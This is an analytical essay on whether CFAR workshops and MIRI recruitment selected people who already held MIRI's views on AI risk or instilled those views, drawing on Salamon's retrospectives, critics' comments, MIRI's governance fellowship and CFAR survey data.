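Salamon's main example of a class that rose for the wrong reasons is internal double crux, a version of double crux in which one person takes both sides of the disagreement. Salamon developed it and led many people through a session on AI risk that lasted about ninety minutes.

The participant holds a conversation with themselves about whether AI risk is real. One side has their abstract knowledge, such as arguments they have heard, and the other has their gut sense of what will happen. Someone might be able to recite the case for catastrophe, for example, and still be saving for a pension. The two sides also discuss whether words such as "AI" refer to anything definite. They pool what they know until they reach a view that the whole person can accept. Salamon hoped that this view would be more accurate than the one the person started with.

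She modelled the exercise partly on how she and other mathematical people read textbooks. They check a proof and accept the theorem, but it still doesn't feel obvious, so they question it from different angles until they see why it has to be true.

The comparison shows how the exercise could go wrong. Textbook proofs are nearly always correct, so a reader whose intuition disagrees with one can safely assume that the intuition needs correcting. But nobody has proved that AI will be catastrophic, so a participant's gut feeling that the argument is wrong may be a real objection that they can't yet put into words, as Arthur couldn't when he heard the talk on computing power. By the middle of a workshop, participants would also have heard days of new material supporting the abstract argument from people who argue about AI for a living.

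Salamon featured internal double crux prominently at AIRCS and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP). She wrote in *Comment reply* that she did so in significant part because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. Looking back, she guessed that it had often let the more verbal part of a person's mind confuse or overpower the rest, even when the verbal part was wrong.

Salamon described a man she called Bob, who had burnt out badly while working directly on AI safety. After a session of internal double crux with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work, and about a year later he was badly burnt out again. Salamon said she had a number of similar stories about other people and other inner disagreements. Together, the stories led her to think that people often used the technique to talk themselves into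 things they had some other reason for wanting to believe.

Bob's case is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because he had already worked on AI safety and presumably thought the danger was real before the session. The session changed his opinion of a risk to himself. People who return to a job that exhausted them often get exhausted again, whether or not they have taken a class. But his worry was correct, and the exercise had removed it. If it could remove a worry based on painful experience, it could probably also remove a programmer's vague sense that the case for AI risk was too neat.

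A participant defended the exercise in the comments. They said they had been told to be open to either side being right, not to let the verbal side give the other a stupid name, and to let the non-verbal side answer in its own way, often by picturing what would happen. They had learned from the class how to listen to feelings they couldn't put into words, and once they had heard both sides, the answer was usually obvious. They said they would be surprised if most participants came away listening less to such feelings, and asked whether Salamon's example was representative.

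Both could be right, because the same exercise can work differently depending on what is at stake. Someone using it to decide whether to move house has no audience, but a participant at AIRCS was staying with people who might offer them a job and whose good opinion they probably wanted. Salamon listed motives like these among the things that had gone wrong: participants wanted to belong, to feel impressive, or to win a teacher's favour, and instructors wanted influence. She added that if an organisation looks for people with a certain kind of mind, would-be recruits will want to appear to have it.

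This last point makes it harder to distinguish selecting people for how they think from instilling that way of thinking in them. Once candidates can tell what a recruiter is looking for, some will start to imitate it, and after several workshops they may come to think that way sincerely.

Salamon also described how such a group can come to pressure people's private thoughts. Its members accept that certain people can fix psychological problems, and that whatever gets in the way of the cause is probably a psychological problem. The people trusted to fix these problems may also have power over somebody's career. She agreed that causes like CFAR's tend to turn into cults, but thought that universities and middle-class America also restrict what people can think. She didn't want anyone to conclude that they should hold only normal opinions.

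### Managing impressions

Candidates couldn't inspect MIRI's private research, so Salamon wanted AIRCS to show them how well she and MIRI's people could think, which would help them better guess whether the research was any good. She told herself at the time that she was giving them true evidence, but in *Comment reply* she admitted that she had worked backwards from wanting participants to trust her and the organisations she worked with.

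Because of this goal, she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She gave opinions on alignment when she could see how to defend them, relying on her guesses about what Yudkowsky thought or what was correct. She often kept quiet about her views when they would probably look foolish, or when they went against MIRI orthodoxy and seemed likely to be wrong. She also chose classes and arranged the workshop partly to make the staff seem competent to participants.

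Salamon called this minor deceptiveness and said it was fairly normal. Any employer shows its best side to job candidates, who expect this and can allow for it. But AIRCS encouraged participants to talk openly about their feelings and personal problems, so they had less reason to suspect that their hosts were being careful. The carefulness also made the workshops poorer evidence of how well the hosts thought, since it helps to see people ask basic questions, get things wrong and recover.

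Because Salamon held back her disagreements with MIRI, participants missed the chance to see a member of its board disagree with it. They may not have missed many good arguments against MIRI, since she believed the views she held back were probably mistaken. Participants such as Arthur were holding back too, so participants and staff may each have overestimated how much the other agreed with MIRI.

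In 2016 Salamon had promised to use only methods that would still work on participants who understood them. Choosing classes to look competent fails this condition, because participants who knew about it would have been less impressed. One commenter suggested that the staff could have run the same workshop and admitted at the end what they had done and why. This would have been better than silence, and most participants would have heard it before they had to decide about a job, but they would already have formed friendships and opinions by then.

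### Alec's question

A month before she published *Comment reply*, Salamon had proposed the term "narrative syncing" for statements whose main purpose is to get a group to think or talk about something in the same way. Many such statements are harmless, such as an organiser's announcement that a seminar will be at three on Wednesdays, or a child's statement in a game that the sand is lava. Salamon was concerned about those that sound like information about the world, because listeners may take them for facts or sense that they shouldn't question them.

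She illustrated this with Alec, a composite of several AIRCS participants, who asks what career he should choose to help with AI risk. She imagined three ways of answering him.

In the first, she tries to tell the truth, saying that she isn't sure, that her own ideas are confused, and that he should try to develop his own picture of how things could go well. She mentions that she likes MIRI, which is hiring, and that Christiano is looking for machine learning engineers, but she doesn't know of any career that is reliably useful. Alec is visibly frustrated and asks why he even signed up for the program.

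In the second, she tells him that most people should probably study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to safety organisations. Alec is satisfied, but she feels vaguely dirty afterwards.

Salamon came to think that Alec had really been asking how to become a member of the group. She thought he wanted to know which careers would make her, MIRI and the effective altruists regard him as committed, and wanted them to take some of the responsibility for his choice. She answered truthfully, but didn't tell him that she was refusing both requests. This was even more confusing because, elsewhere in the workshop, she had signalled that she did help decide who belonged and which ideas were legitimate.

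In the third answer, she tells Alec that the group tries to have no approved view and encourages people to form their own. She says funding is plentiful, so if he develops a research idea he will almost certainly find money for it, and she offers to help him look. She is happy to share her own opinions but warns that she may change them and that others disagree. Salamon acknowledged that this is still narrative syncing, but it is openly about how the group behaves, and Alec won't mistake it for a fact about AI.

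She also conceded that it might mislead him about how the group really behaved. It probably would have, given what she wrote a month later about keeping quiet when she disagreed with MIRI. At a 2019 workshop, "we have no approved view" would have described what she hoped for rather than how the group behaved.

Alec is relevant to the question of who was persuaded because he might do everything the staff wanted without being persuaded of anything. If he took the second answer as a condition of entry, he could study machine learning, apply to MIRI and learn to talk about AI as its staff did, and anyone who met him a year later would reasonably think he had been converted.

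Some readers thought Salamon was being unfair to him. One said that somebody who has just learned about AI risk would naturally ask an experienced person where to start, and that they would have felt insulted by the suggestion that they wanted an answer vetted by the group. This reader had once asked a cook how much salt to add to a dish, and the cook's "I don't know" had sounded like a refusal to help. The reader thought the cook should have explained that the amount depends on the salt and the other ingredients, so cooks add a little, taste and adjust. An expert on AI risk could likewise say that nobody knows yet, even after years of research, which would be more informative than "I'm not sure." Somebody replied that nobody in alignment knows how to cook.

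The objection is strong, because Salamon had inferred what Alec wanted mostly from tone and body language. But a newcomer who only wanted expert advice would still have had trouble telling who the experts were, and the people giving advice at AIRCS were often also hiring.

Other readers saw narrative syncing as an ordinary part of leadership. One proposed calling it "leadership language" and argued that experts may have decent reasons for pressing an uninformed newcomer to defer, such as having no time to explain everything or knowing that the newcomer has raised a real difficulty that can wait. Another worried about people who aren't used to thinking for themselves. This reader thought AI risk was a bad subject for them to practise on, because the stakes are high and results are slow to appear. Without guidance, the reader feared, they might give up, be unable to decide, or listen to someone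 with fewer scruples about giving orders.

One commenter wrote an answer that seems better than any of Salamon's. The commenter gives Alec the directions he asked for by naming the usual careers, and tells him to drop the advice as soon as he stops believing it. The answer also acknowledges that although many people consider these careers the best options, others disagree and nobody really knows.

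Salamon agreed that one example wasn't persuasive by itself and that different people in Alec's place could want different things, so she gave more examples. Employees at a start-up often feel they should repeat its plan for success as though they believed it, and chief executives had told her they felt this pressure too. In another example, a newcomer joins a discussion already under way and questions something everyone has been assuming. The others don't want to stop, so they "explain" why it is true in a tone that invites the newcomer to give in. She thought they should ask the newcomer to assume it for now instead. A sceptic at AIRCS could easily have been in this position when people discussing how to align AI took the danger for granted.

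Another commenter compared the workshops to a go club. Someone who takes the members' advice on how to improve at go will become both a better player and more like the other members, so it hardly matters which they wanted. Salamon replied that many places aren't like go clubs. A go player who follows bad advice soon starts losing games, but somebody who follows bad advice about AI safety may never find out it was bad. By the end of the discussion, she had decided that she objected most to social pressure against asking questions and speaking freely, which a leader can avoid while still leading.

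### From narrative syncing to "believing in"

In *Believing In* (February 2024), Salamon recalled an early CFAR test session in which she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At the time she thought they didn't understand what a belief was. By 2024 she had changed her mind and thought that people use the word for two different and equally useful things.

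A belief in her original sense is like a bet on something the belief doesn't affect, such as whether it will snow tomorrow. To "believe in" something is more like backing a project on Kickstarter, a website where a project gets its money only if enough people pledge. A baker who believes in his bakery puts effort into it and wants others to know it. He may keep going through considerable hardship and still not be very surprised if the business fails.

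In a comment on her 2022 post, Salamon wrote that "narrative syncing" had described this behaviour only from the outside, and that someone who repeats a group's hopeful plan may be sincerely committing to it. She still wanted a term for people who keep using the words when they are no longer committed, for instance to manipulate others.

She suggested telling honest commitment from deception by asking whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker had arrived at it. She had set much the same condition for CFAR in 2016. A researcher's statement that "I'm giving my career to this, though it will probably fail" would meet the condition, but the effort to make AIRCS look impressive would not.

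The distinction is useful for understanding MIRI because part of its worldview is a prediction and part is closer to a project. People can believe in MIRI's approach by working on it, even if they think its chances are poor. The claim that AI will be catastrophic by default is a prediction, and a group's enthusiasm doesn't make it more likely to be true. The danger is that people committed to the project come to treat the prediction as part of that commitment, so that doubting it feels like letting their colleagues down.

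Reviewers of *Believing In* disagreed about how new the idea was. One said it had made them much more motivated to do things they found meaningful. Another thought that "believing in" something was only an ordinary prediction that investing in it would be worthwhile, plus a public commitment, and suspected that some of Salamon's examples were just useful self-deception. A third at first feared that the idea would spread faster than it deserved and disrupt a community of independent thinkers, but later found it helpful.

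### How good a witness she is

Salamon ran these programs, developed the exercise and knew why she had promoted it. She had little to gain from saying that she had wanted an ideology to control people, so she is probably telling the truth about her motives as she now understands them.

Her account is weaker evidence of how the workshops affected participants. She labelled *Comment reply* as personal guesswork, wrote it without consulting most of the people who had worked on the programs, and mainly discussed her own part because she didn't want to speak for them. She didn't say how many people took AI risk more seriously after internal double crux, or how many still did a year later. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the exercise changed most people's minds or whether a few who already half agreed spoke more confidently afterwards. She was also experimenting with new workshops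 meant to keep people's attention on the outside world, which may have inclined her to blame the old ones for too little contact with it.

In 2025 a former colleague made a more serious accusation about CFAR's past workshops. The colleague said that some staff had agendas they often didn't disclose and didn't reliably put participants' interests first, although more than 95 percent of participants seemed to have had no such problem. Salamon disputed this, saying that she had generally told people about her hopes of recruiting them for AI safety when those hopes were relevant to how she dealt with them. The mistake she had admitted concerned narrative syncing and how the community was set up, and she maintained that she had met her obligations to individual participants. The colleague said they could not be fully specific, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge between the two accounts.

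### Finding people or changing them

Some readers of *Comment reply* thought Salamon overstated the effects of CFAR's teaching, both good and bad. A former CFAR employee posting as Unreal suggested that finding people who already had the right qualities might have mattered most, and that there may not have been many of them. Unreal added that nobody knew exactly what to look for, and that training might take ten years to show results, in which case CFAR could easily have been changing its classes in response to the wrong signs. An attendee of CFAR's first workshop, in May 2012, recalled thinking then that it was "almost all selection effects" and that the point was to meet people from the internet. This person was later surprised when CFAR produced a handful of techniques that seemed real.

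These commenters were discussing how capable people became, whereas Salamon was mostly worried about what they came to believe. A short workshop could easily change what people say about AI while doing little to improve their reasoning. So even if CFAR's most capable graduates were already capable when they arrived, CFAR could still have changed many opinions.

Other participants credited CFAR with making them more independent. One said the workshops had permanently increased their sense of agency, roughly their confidence that they could choose what to do and act on it, but doubted that this had happened to most people. Salamon likewise counted it among CFAR's successes that participants often seemed more awake and more able to reflect and choose, at least for the four days of a workshop and to a lesser extent for several months afterwards. Such people should have been harder to talk into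 things. But being readier to act on one's convictions helps only if those convictions are sound, and some participants may have been acting on ones they had just picked up.

She also listed encouraging more people to read the Sequences among the successes. Some participants may therefore have left a workshop unconvinced, then come to agree with MIRI months later after reading Yudkowsky's essays. A recruiter who met them after that would have thought they had reached that view on their own.

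## 2023 to 2026: CFAR returns without recruiting and MIRI recruits differently

By the time CFAR reopened its workshops in 2025, MIRI no longer looked to it for researchers. MIRI had changed its work, so it wanted different people.

### MIRI takes its case to the public

In its December 2025 fundraising post, MIRI wrote that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022. It then turned to communication and AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties and inspections that might keep AI under control. In a 2024 strategy post, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It believed that nothing less would prevent a misaligned AI from destroying humanity. MIRI still supports a little alignment research.

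By April 2024, MIRI's *Career Opportunities* listed openings for a researcher and a writer on a new technical governance team. The researcher advertisement, *Technical Governance Researcher*, dates MIRI's change of focus to summer 2023. It requires no degree but favours people who have drafted legislation, know how AI chips are made or have done good work on AI safety. The team would have little use for a brilliant Haskell programmer with no interest in policy, who might have suited MIRI in 2018.

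Candidates must also be "broadly aligned with MIRI's values" and willing to work towards its goals, which the advertisement summarises as the world's need to build an Off Switch for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team's research agenda, uses the term for the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI internationally. In its preferred scenario, countries build the Off Switch and later use it for a coordinated halt.

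AIRCS had no such condition, and MIRI flew Arthur to California after he had told it he doubted the importance of its work. The new requirement is normal for an organisation that campaigns for a policy. A charity that wants to ban smoking in restaurants wouldn't hire a researcher who opposed the ban. But it means outsiders can learn very little about whether a halt is a good idea from the team's unanimous support for one.

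Staff can still disagree about many things. According to the advertisement, applicants shouldn't be afraid to point out flaws in their own or others' thinking, and Joe Collman, a researcher on the team, writes that its members' views "do vary".

MIRI's communications staff spent most of 2025 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. That December, MIRI announced that it hoped to hire two to eight more people to get "the MIRI worldview in front of as many eyes as possible". It wanted to hear first from people in its existing network, and planned to search more widely on LinkedIn from January.

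Promising applicants would do a trial task for $150, and those who did it well would get an interview. In the full advertisement, MIRI doesn't ask applicants to agree with the message, though few people who disliked it would want the job. One of the new staff would study which explanations worked. MIRI imagined this person trying half a dozen metaphors on the public to find the one that seemed to "click".

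In 2016 Salamon called this kind of work signal boosting and promised that CFAR would do something else. MIRI now does it openly, though the metaphor people grasp most easily may not be the most accurate.

The campaign may also bring MIRI future staff whom the book has already persuaded, much as the Sequences once did.

The number of people MIRI could hire depended partly on its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI aimed to raise $6 million and reported raising just over $1.8 million.

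### A fellowship with work to show for it

In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for a research fellowship with the Technical Governance Team. Fellows would work forty hours a week for eight weeks, at $1,200 a week. They would spend the first week together in Berkeley, with MIRI paying for flights and housing, and would choose a project from the team's list or design one related to its agenda. The team would guide them through the project over the next seven weeks, which most would spend working from home.

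One suggested project was to find out which signals from a computer chip reveal that its owner is secretly training an AI. Another was to work out what legal powers an American president has to halt AI development. The team said one of its main goals was to find full-time staff.

The organisers had hoped to start the fellowship early in 2026, but MIRI's *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research* (2026) places it in the summer. They had planned to choose dates that suited the best applicants. In a reply under MIRI's *Announcing*, one organiser said the team wanted only five to twenty fellows, so one strong candidate's availability could decide the timing.

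Strong applicants would "care deeply about existential risk", have experience in research or policy, and be able to work alone for long stretches. The application took 45 to 60 minutes. On LessWrong, one reader suggested starting with a short form to avoid wasting the time of people who had little chance. An organiser replied that MIRI often relied on written answers even for the first screening.

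Another reader then asked why the team didn't set one question and tell applicants what it was looking for, so that those who already knew would have no advantage. Salamon had seen a similar problem at CFAR, where would-be recruits wanted to appear to have the kind of mind the organisation valued. Long written answers probably show how well someone thinks, but they also let an applicant who has read MIRI's papers imitate them.

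MIRI also expected applicants to have learned about the field elsewhere. In September 2026 it wrote that promising researchers had usually spent significant time learning the subject before joining a fellowship. It published its fellows' reading lists for people who had finished an introductory course such as AI Safety Fundamentals. Aaron Scher, one of the team's researchers, had taken a similar route. According to MIRI, he finished a psychology degree in 2022, spent about a year learning about AI safety, did research with a training program called MATS, and managed four research teams in another called SPAR. Such programs now provide much of the introduction to the field that AIRCS once did, so MIRI can select from people others have already taught.

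By September 2026, MIRI listed two reports by fellows on the team's blog. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examined trusted execution environments, protected parts of a computer that might let inspectors check how someone is using an AI without reading private data. It isn't clear whether these environments are secure enough for this.

The other report tested a weak point in MIRI's draft international agreement, which would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A company might get round this limit by training a smaller model and letting it think for longer whenever someone uses it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that longer thinking helps less and less and eventually stops helping. On one science test, models trained with a tenth as much computing had to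 produce about fourteen times as much text to match the larger models' score.

A second way around the limit, which looked harder to rule out, was for a company to have one model think at length about many problems and then train a better model on its answers. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe whether companies were doing this but found that it was quickly becoming cheaper, since the cost of running a standard set of tests was falling about 73-fold a year. The report concluded that limits on training remain useful, though the evidence is mixed.

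Both reports carry a notice that they don't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Ruiloba Portilla's mentor was Peter Barnett, one of the two people who had announced the fellowship. A fellow could therefore publicly look for flaws in the team's proposal while being mentored by someone who might want to hire them.

MIRI's research was secret, so AIRCS candidates had to judge it by the people doing it. Applicants to the fellowship could read the team's agenda and draft agreement before applying, and outsiders can now read what at least two of the fellows produced. The staff could judge a fellow on seven weeks of research, whereas AIRCS staff relied on interviews, several days of conversation and sometimes a programming task. The fellowship was also less intimate because fellows worked from home. Arthur discussed personal problems at AIRCS with someone who might assess him, which a fellow working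 on chip security has little reason to do. Fellows could also see their friends in the evening, and those friends could tell them that the whole project was absurd.

But the fellowship was meant for people who already cared deeply about existential risk, while AIRCS had welcomed people with no previous interest in AI safety, so the fellowship had less opportunity to change anyone's mind about whether AI is dangerous. It could still strengthen a fellow's support for a halt, since people who spend two months working out how to enforce a treaty may grow attached to it. Fellows could question whether a particular limit would work, but someone who thought any halt would be a mistake would have struggled to fit a project into an agenda that favours one.

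### CFAR reopens

In September 2025, CFAR announced two pilot workshops, one in California from 5 to 9 November and one near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January 2026. Salamon asked people to call CFAR "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because it no longer wanted to seem like the one official place for the subject. After readers told her this sounded odd, she accepted "the" wherever "a" was inconvenient.

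The format was much the same as before, and roughly two thirds of the classes were old ones. CFAR's provisional list of the old classes included Focusing but not internal double crux, the exercise Salamon had come to distrust. The new classes covered subjects such as pride in craftsmanship and where people find the energy for hard or socially courageous work. Guests could keep a log of the times their reactions surprised them. Salamon wanted the workshop to feel like a convention of hobbyists from several schools of thought, who might teach the staff something.

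In a footnote, she explained that in 2020 she had begun to doubt certain ways of getting many people to share one picture of the world, such as the US Democratic Party's strategy. She thought her work at CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had involved too much of this.

In its fundraising post that December, CFAR explained its break with recruiting more fully, saying it was no longer working backwards from a goal such as finding people for AI safety or persuading them to support better AI policies. Salamon still described her own motives as "complicated" and partly related to AI safety. Guests may meet an instructor who worries a great deal about AI, but CFAR no longer counts it as a success if guests go to work on AI.

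When CFAR gave up recruiting, it also gave up the main reason donors had once supported it. It no longer tells guests that a workshop will make them better effective altruists, or that its instructors have knowledge worth paying for. Fees now range from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and guests who decide two weeks later that the workshop wasn't worth it can ask for a refund. Salamon admitted that CFAR had no proven plan for covering its costs. It could sell its Bodega Bay venue and use the money to operate for a few years, but if the new approach failed financially, she planned to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

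All instructors now work very part-time. Salamon wrote that from 2012 to 2020 many staff worked more than sixty hours a week and many instructors had a very hard time. She also thought that people who got most of their income and sense of purpose elsewhere would find it easier to ask whether CFAR should change or shut down. This could usefully make the workshops less persuasive, because instructors who can more easily question CFAR are more likely to tell guests their doubts.

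Her account of the old CFAR supports this reasoning. Between 2014 and 2020 she would "freak out" when a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she believed many staff would lose heart if even a small, vocal minority said CFAR was doing things wrong. She sometimes withheld information from critics about how CFAR worked, so that they couldn't criticise its plans. The staff, who may have put pressure on guests, were themselves under pressure to keep believing in the organisation.

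One of CFAR's new principles is that participants should try its techniques because they make sense to them, not because of the staff's charisma or supposed knowledge. Salamon compared this to learning chess, where players who lose a piece learn more if they chose the move themselves than if a friend chose it, because they find out what was wrong with their own thinking. She also feared that guests who got used to following CFAR's strange instructions because of vague promises that it would help with AI risk might later follow a cult leader, and she said she spoke from experience.

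The principle is a direct answer to Alec, the composite participant who wanted somebody to tell him which career to choose. It is hard to put into practice because some guests have always come expecting instructions, and they may treat an admired teacher's advice to trust their own judgement as another instruction. Salamon said she would review CFAR's principles every three months and report any change of mind. She intended to close CFAR if it couldn't keep to this principle or find a better version of it.

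### The dispute over the old workshops

Duncan Sabien was the former colleague who accused CFAR's staff in 2025 of neglecting participants' interests. He had long been its curriculum director, wrote its handbook and left in 2019. In the discussion under CFAR's September announcement, he wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. When he first heard of such a plan in June 2022, he had emailed one of the people involved to say that they should leave it to others because they had repeatedly caused harm, but nobody replied.

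Sabien thought that guests at any such workshop are vulnerable, because they spend days rethinking their habits and goals in an isolated place, among instructors with higher status. He said that the agendas he accused some staff of putting first went beyond AI, and that some of the same people were on the new staff. He expected someone to answer that these people had admitted their faults and changed, but he gave that little weight because he had seen them correct one problem and then create another.

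Sabien said that more than 95 percent of participants had no such problem, and that it arose in the few cases where staff thought they could make "some interesting use" of a guest. MIRI wanted only a few of the people who came, so a problem that affected fewer than one guest in twenty could still have affected most of those it hoped to hire. Sabien didn't say that the affected guests were the ones MIRI wanted, and because he refused to give details, there is no way to find out.

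Another commenter warned that nobody can answer a vague accusation and that people may hold it against an organisation for years. Sabien's first comment had a score of minus two from eighteen voters. He pointed out that one would expect such a score if something harmed a few people and left most unharmed, since those who had a good time might not consider what had happened to others.

The same caution applies to the former AIRCS staff member who remembered tensions but no mistreatment. It also applies to another former employee, who had also been a participant and a volunteer, and who credited CFAR with making them more confident and more willing to disagree openly. Both accounts are good evidence that many people benefited, but they can't rule out harm to others.

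Salamon replied that she had felt a duty of care towards participants and had generally been open with them about recruiting. A reader objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest usually remain just as biased, though others trust them more. Salamon, who was answering the charge of concealment, accepted that this might be so and said that disclosure doesn't make anyone neutral.

Salamon admitted to harming people, though mostly not guests at mainline workshops. She had tried to talk with parts of their minds that couldn't cope with outside pressure, sometimes because she assumed that what worked on her would work on them. Most of these people badly wanted to matter to AI safety. Some felt their lives would mean nothing unless they kept working at CFAR or MIRI, so they couldn't face losing jobs that most people would have quit. Someone in that state would find it very hard to conclude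 that MIRI was wrong. Salamon thought she had become better at avoiding such harm but acknowledged that not everyone had reason to believe her.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made a criticism that would apply even if everyone at CFAR meant well. He thought CFAR's earlier programs had often been very helpful, to him and others, but that their group dynamics had also fairly often damaged people's thinking. In his view CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not come close to treating newcomers as "authors of the group narrative". At AIRCS, for example, a guest could dispute a step in a forecast, but the staff had already decided what the group was for and why its work was urgent. Benson-Tilsen doubted that CFAR could solve this by correcting one fault at a time.

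Salamon agreed with him that the problem was hard to patch, and said this was more or less why the relaunch had taken her five years. She had already admitted to this kind of mistake. She thought the workshops had probably been good for people on the whole, particularly those who "passed through briefly" and kept other influences. But most of the people who went to work for MIRI were not in that group. They often attended several workshops, then took jobs among colleagues who shared the same outlook.

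Benson-Tilsen's criticism explains more about agreement at MIRI than Sabien's does, because a group can pressure newcomers even if everyone in it is kind and honest. It also fits Salamon's account of AIRCS. Sabien's accusation is more serious, but it lacks the details needed to show how staff influenced anyone's beliefs about AI.

The Longterm Wiki lists Sabien, the harshest public critic of CFAR's relaunch, as the author of MIRI's December 2025 call for communications staff, published three months after CFAR's announcement. Since he was helping MIRI to recruit, his criticism is unlikely to have come from hostility towards people who worry about AI.

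Another reader asked why rationality workshops sometimes set off psychosis. Salamon knew of two manic or psychotic episodes at or soon after CFAR's longer events, among about 1,800 people. She knew of a third in someone CFAR had accepted but who hadn't yet attended. These are only the cases she heard about, and there are too few to show whether the workshops caused the episodes. CFAR now tells people with a history of mania or psychosis that they probably shouldn't come.

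### What the November guests said

The November 2025 workshop was CFAR's first mainline workshop since 2022, and CFAR reported that it went "quite well". The next workshop on its calendar after the January workshop in Texas was scheduled for 30 September to 4 October 2026.

In CFAR's fundraising post, Salamon wrote that she felt relaxed around the participants at the November workshop, and that another instructor, Jack Carroll, reported liking the participants for the first time instead of feeling "at war". She also wrote that participants remarked more often than usual on how friendly rationalists are in person. On the exit survey, they gave their highest rating to Questing, a three-and-a-half-hour session in which they worked in pairs. One partner chose something to work on and the other helped as directed, and they swapped roles after about ten minutes. Similar activities at earlier workshops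 had left many people feeling hurried or even attacked.

Salamon took these reactions as signs that the staff had stopped trying to do things to their guests. The popularity of Questing supports her a little, because the person with the problem was in charge during it. But many participants had also been glad they came to the old workshops, and guests can enjoy a workshop and still feel they ought to agree with the people running it. Those who like their hosts may be especially reluctant to contradict them.

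The end of recruiting is better evidence that the pressure has eased, since participants who argue with an instructor no longer risk losing a chance at a job at MIRI. Some may still want the staff's approval or a place among the alumni. CFAR could learn more by having an outsider ask participants, some months after the workshop, which of the instructors' opinions they had rejected and whether they had felt able to say so at the time.

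## What the figures show about selection and instilling

CFAR, Open Philanthropy and a member of MIRI's staff ran surveys relevant to how people came to work on AI risk. None of the published results compare what the same people believed about AI before and after a workshop, so nobody can calculate how much of the agreement at MIRI came from the workshops. The surveys do give evidence about parts of that calculation, and an example with made-up numbers helps show which parts.

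### An invented example

Nobody has measured what share of people hold MIRI's worldview at each stage of recruitment, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 percent of computer scientists hold it, along with 50 percent of those who apply to a workshop and 60 percent of those the organisers admit. Suppose also that 75 percent of participants hold it by the last day, as do 95 percent of the people MIRI goes on to hire.

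| Group | Share holding the view | Rise | Source of the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer scientists | 10% | | |
| Applicants | 50% | 40 points | Who applies |
| People admitted | 60% | 10 points | Whom the organisers admit |
| Participants on the last day | 75% | 15 points | Minds changed at the workshop |
| Hires | 95% | 20 points | Whom MIRI hires |

The hires are 85 points above computer scientists in general, and the workshop accounts for 15 of those points. Someone with figures only for the people admitted and the people hired would see a rise of 35 points. They would probably credit all of it to the workshop, because it came in between, and so estimate its effect at more than double the real figure.

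Percentage points also understate the effect of hiring. If the organisers admit 100 people, 75 of them hold the view on the last day, and MIRI hires 20 of them, including 19 who hold it, then a believer has about a 25 percent chance of a job and a doubter has 4 percent. Believers are therefore more than six times as likely to be hired, while the workshop only doubles the ratio of believers to doubters, from 60:40 to 75:25. Who applies matters most on either scale, since computer scientists who hold the view are nine times as likely to apply as those who don't.

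The workshop would have converted about four of the 19 if no participants dropped the view while there and MIRI paid no attention to when people had acquired it. In that case, 60 of the 75 believers brought the view with them and 15, or a fifth, acquired it at the workshop. The first assumption matters because a workshop can also put people off. If five participants dropped the view and twenty adopted it, the share on the last day would still be 75 percent, but about five of the 19 would be converts.

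The second assumption matters more. Recruiters might prefer recent converts, who have just shown that they can change their minds and may be enthusiastic. If a convert were twice as likely to get a job as a long-standing believer, about six of the 19 would be converts. Recruiters might instead prefer long-standing believers, because they know the subject and are less likely to lose interest. If long-standing believers were twice as likely to get a job, about two would be converts. In principle, the percentages in the table are consistent with any number of converts from none to fifteen. MIRI turned Arthur down for lack of background in AI safety, which suggests that it preferred long-standing believers, but that is only one case.

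To replace the invented numbers with real ones, somebody would have had to ask participants about AI before they arrived and again on the last day, then track whom MIRI hired.

### What CFAR measured before and after

CFAR did survey people twice, but about other things. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) covers people who attended CFAR's four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. CFAR surveyed them about a week before the workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 (69 percent) completed the second.

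The results covered wellbeing, personality, habits and productivity. Keys said CFAR also hoped to improve how people form beliefs and what effect they have on the world, but the study didn't focus on either. The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. It confirmed the finding of a small randomised trial CFAR ran in 2012 that participants became emotionally steadier and more confident of solving their problems.

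Participants improved modestly on many measures. Life satisfaction rose by 0.17 standard deviations, conscientiousness by 0.24, and a score for how well people planned and finished their projects by 0.45. Income, working hours and openness to experience didn't change. There was no clear evidence of better reasoning. One question described a married man looking at Anne, who is looking at an unmarried man, and asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. The share who got this right rose from 34 percent before the workshop to 43 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small. Salamon had hoped that better reasoning would lead people to take AI risk seriously. This study gives that idea little support, but it was too small to rule the idea out.

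The study also shows how easily an observer can mistake selection for teaching. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, those who had attended a CFAR workshop were more inclined than the others to think that people can change themselves, an attitude psychologists call a growth mindset. But the participants Keys studied averaged 3.04 on a four-point scale before their workshop, already higher than the 2013 alumni average of 2.86, and their average had barely changed a year later. Keys took this as some evidence that people with a growth mindset are more likely to attend, but noted that the study couldn't rule out a workshop effect as large as the 2013 survey had suggested.

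The second difference in the 2013 survey held up better. Alumni said they found useful new techniques for thinking or working about twice as often as other readers did. Keys's participants found one every 98 days before the workshop and one every 59 days afterwards. Comparing alumni with outsiders had given the same kind of result for both traits, although one difference probably came from selection and the other may well have come from the workshop. If somebody had found that CFAR's alumni worried more about AI than other LessWrong readers did, either selection or the workshop could have been the cause.

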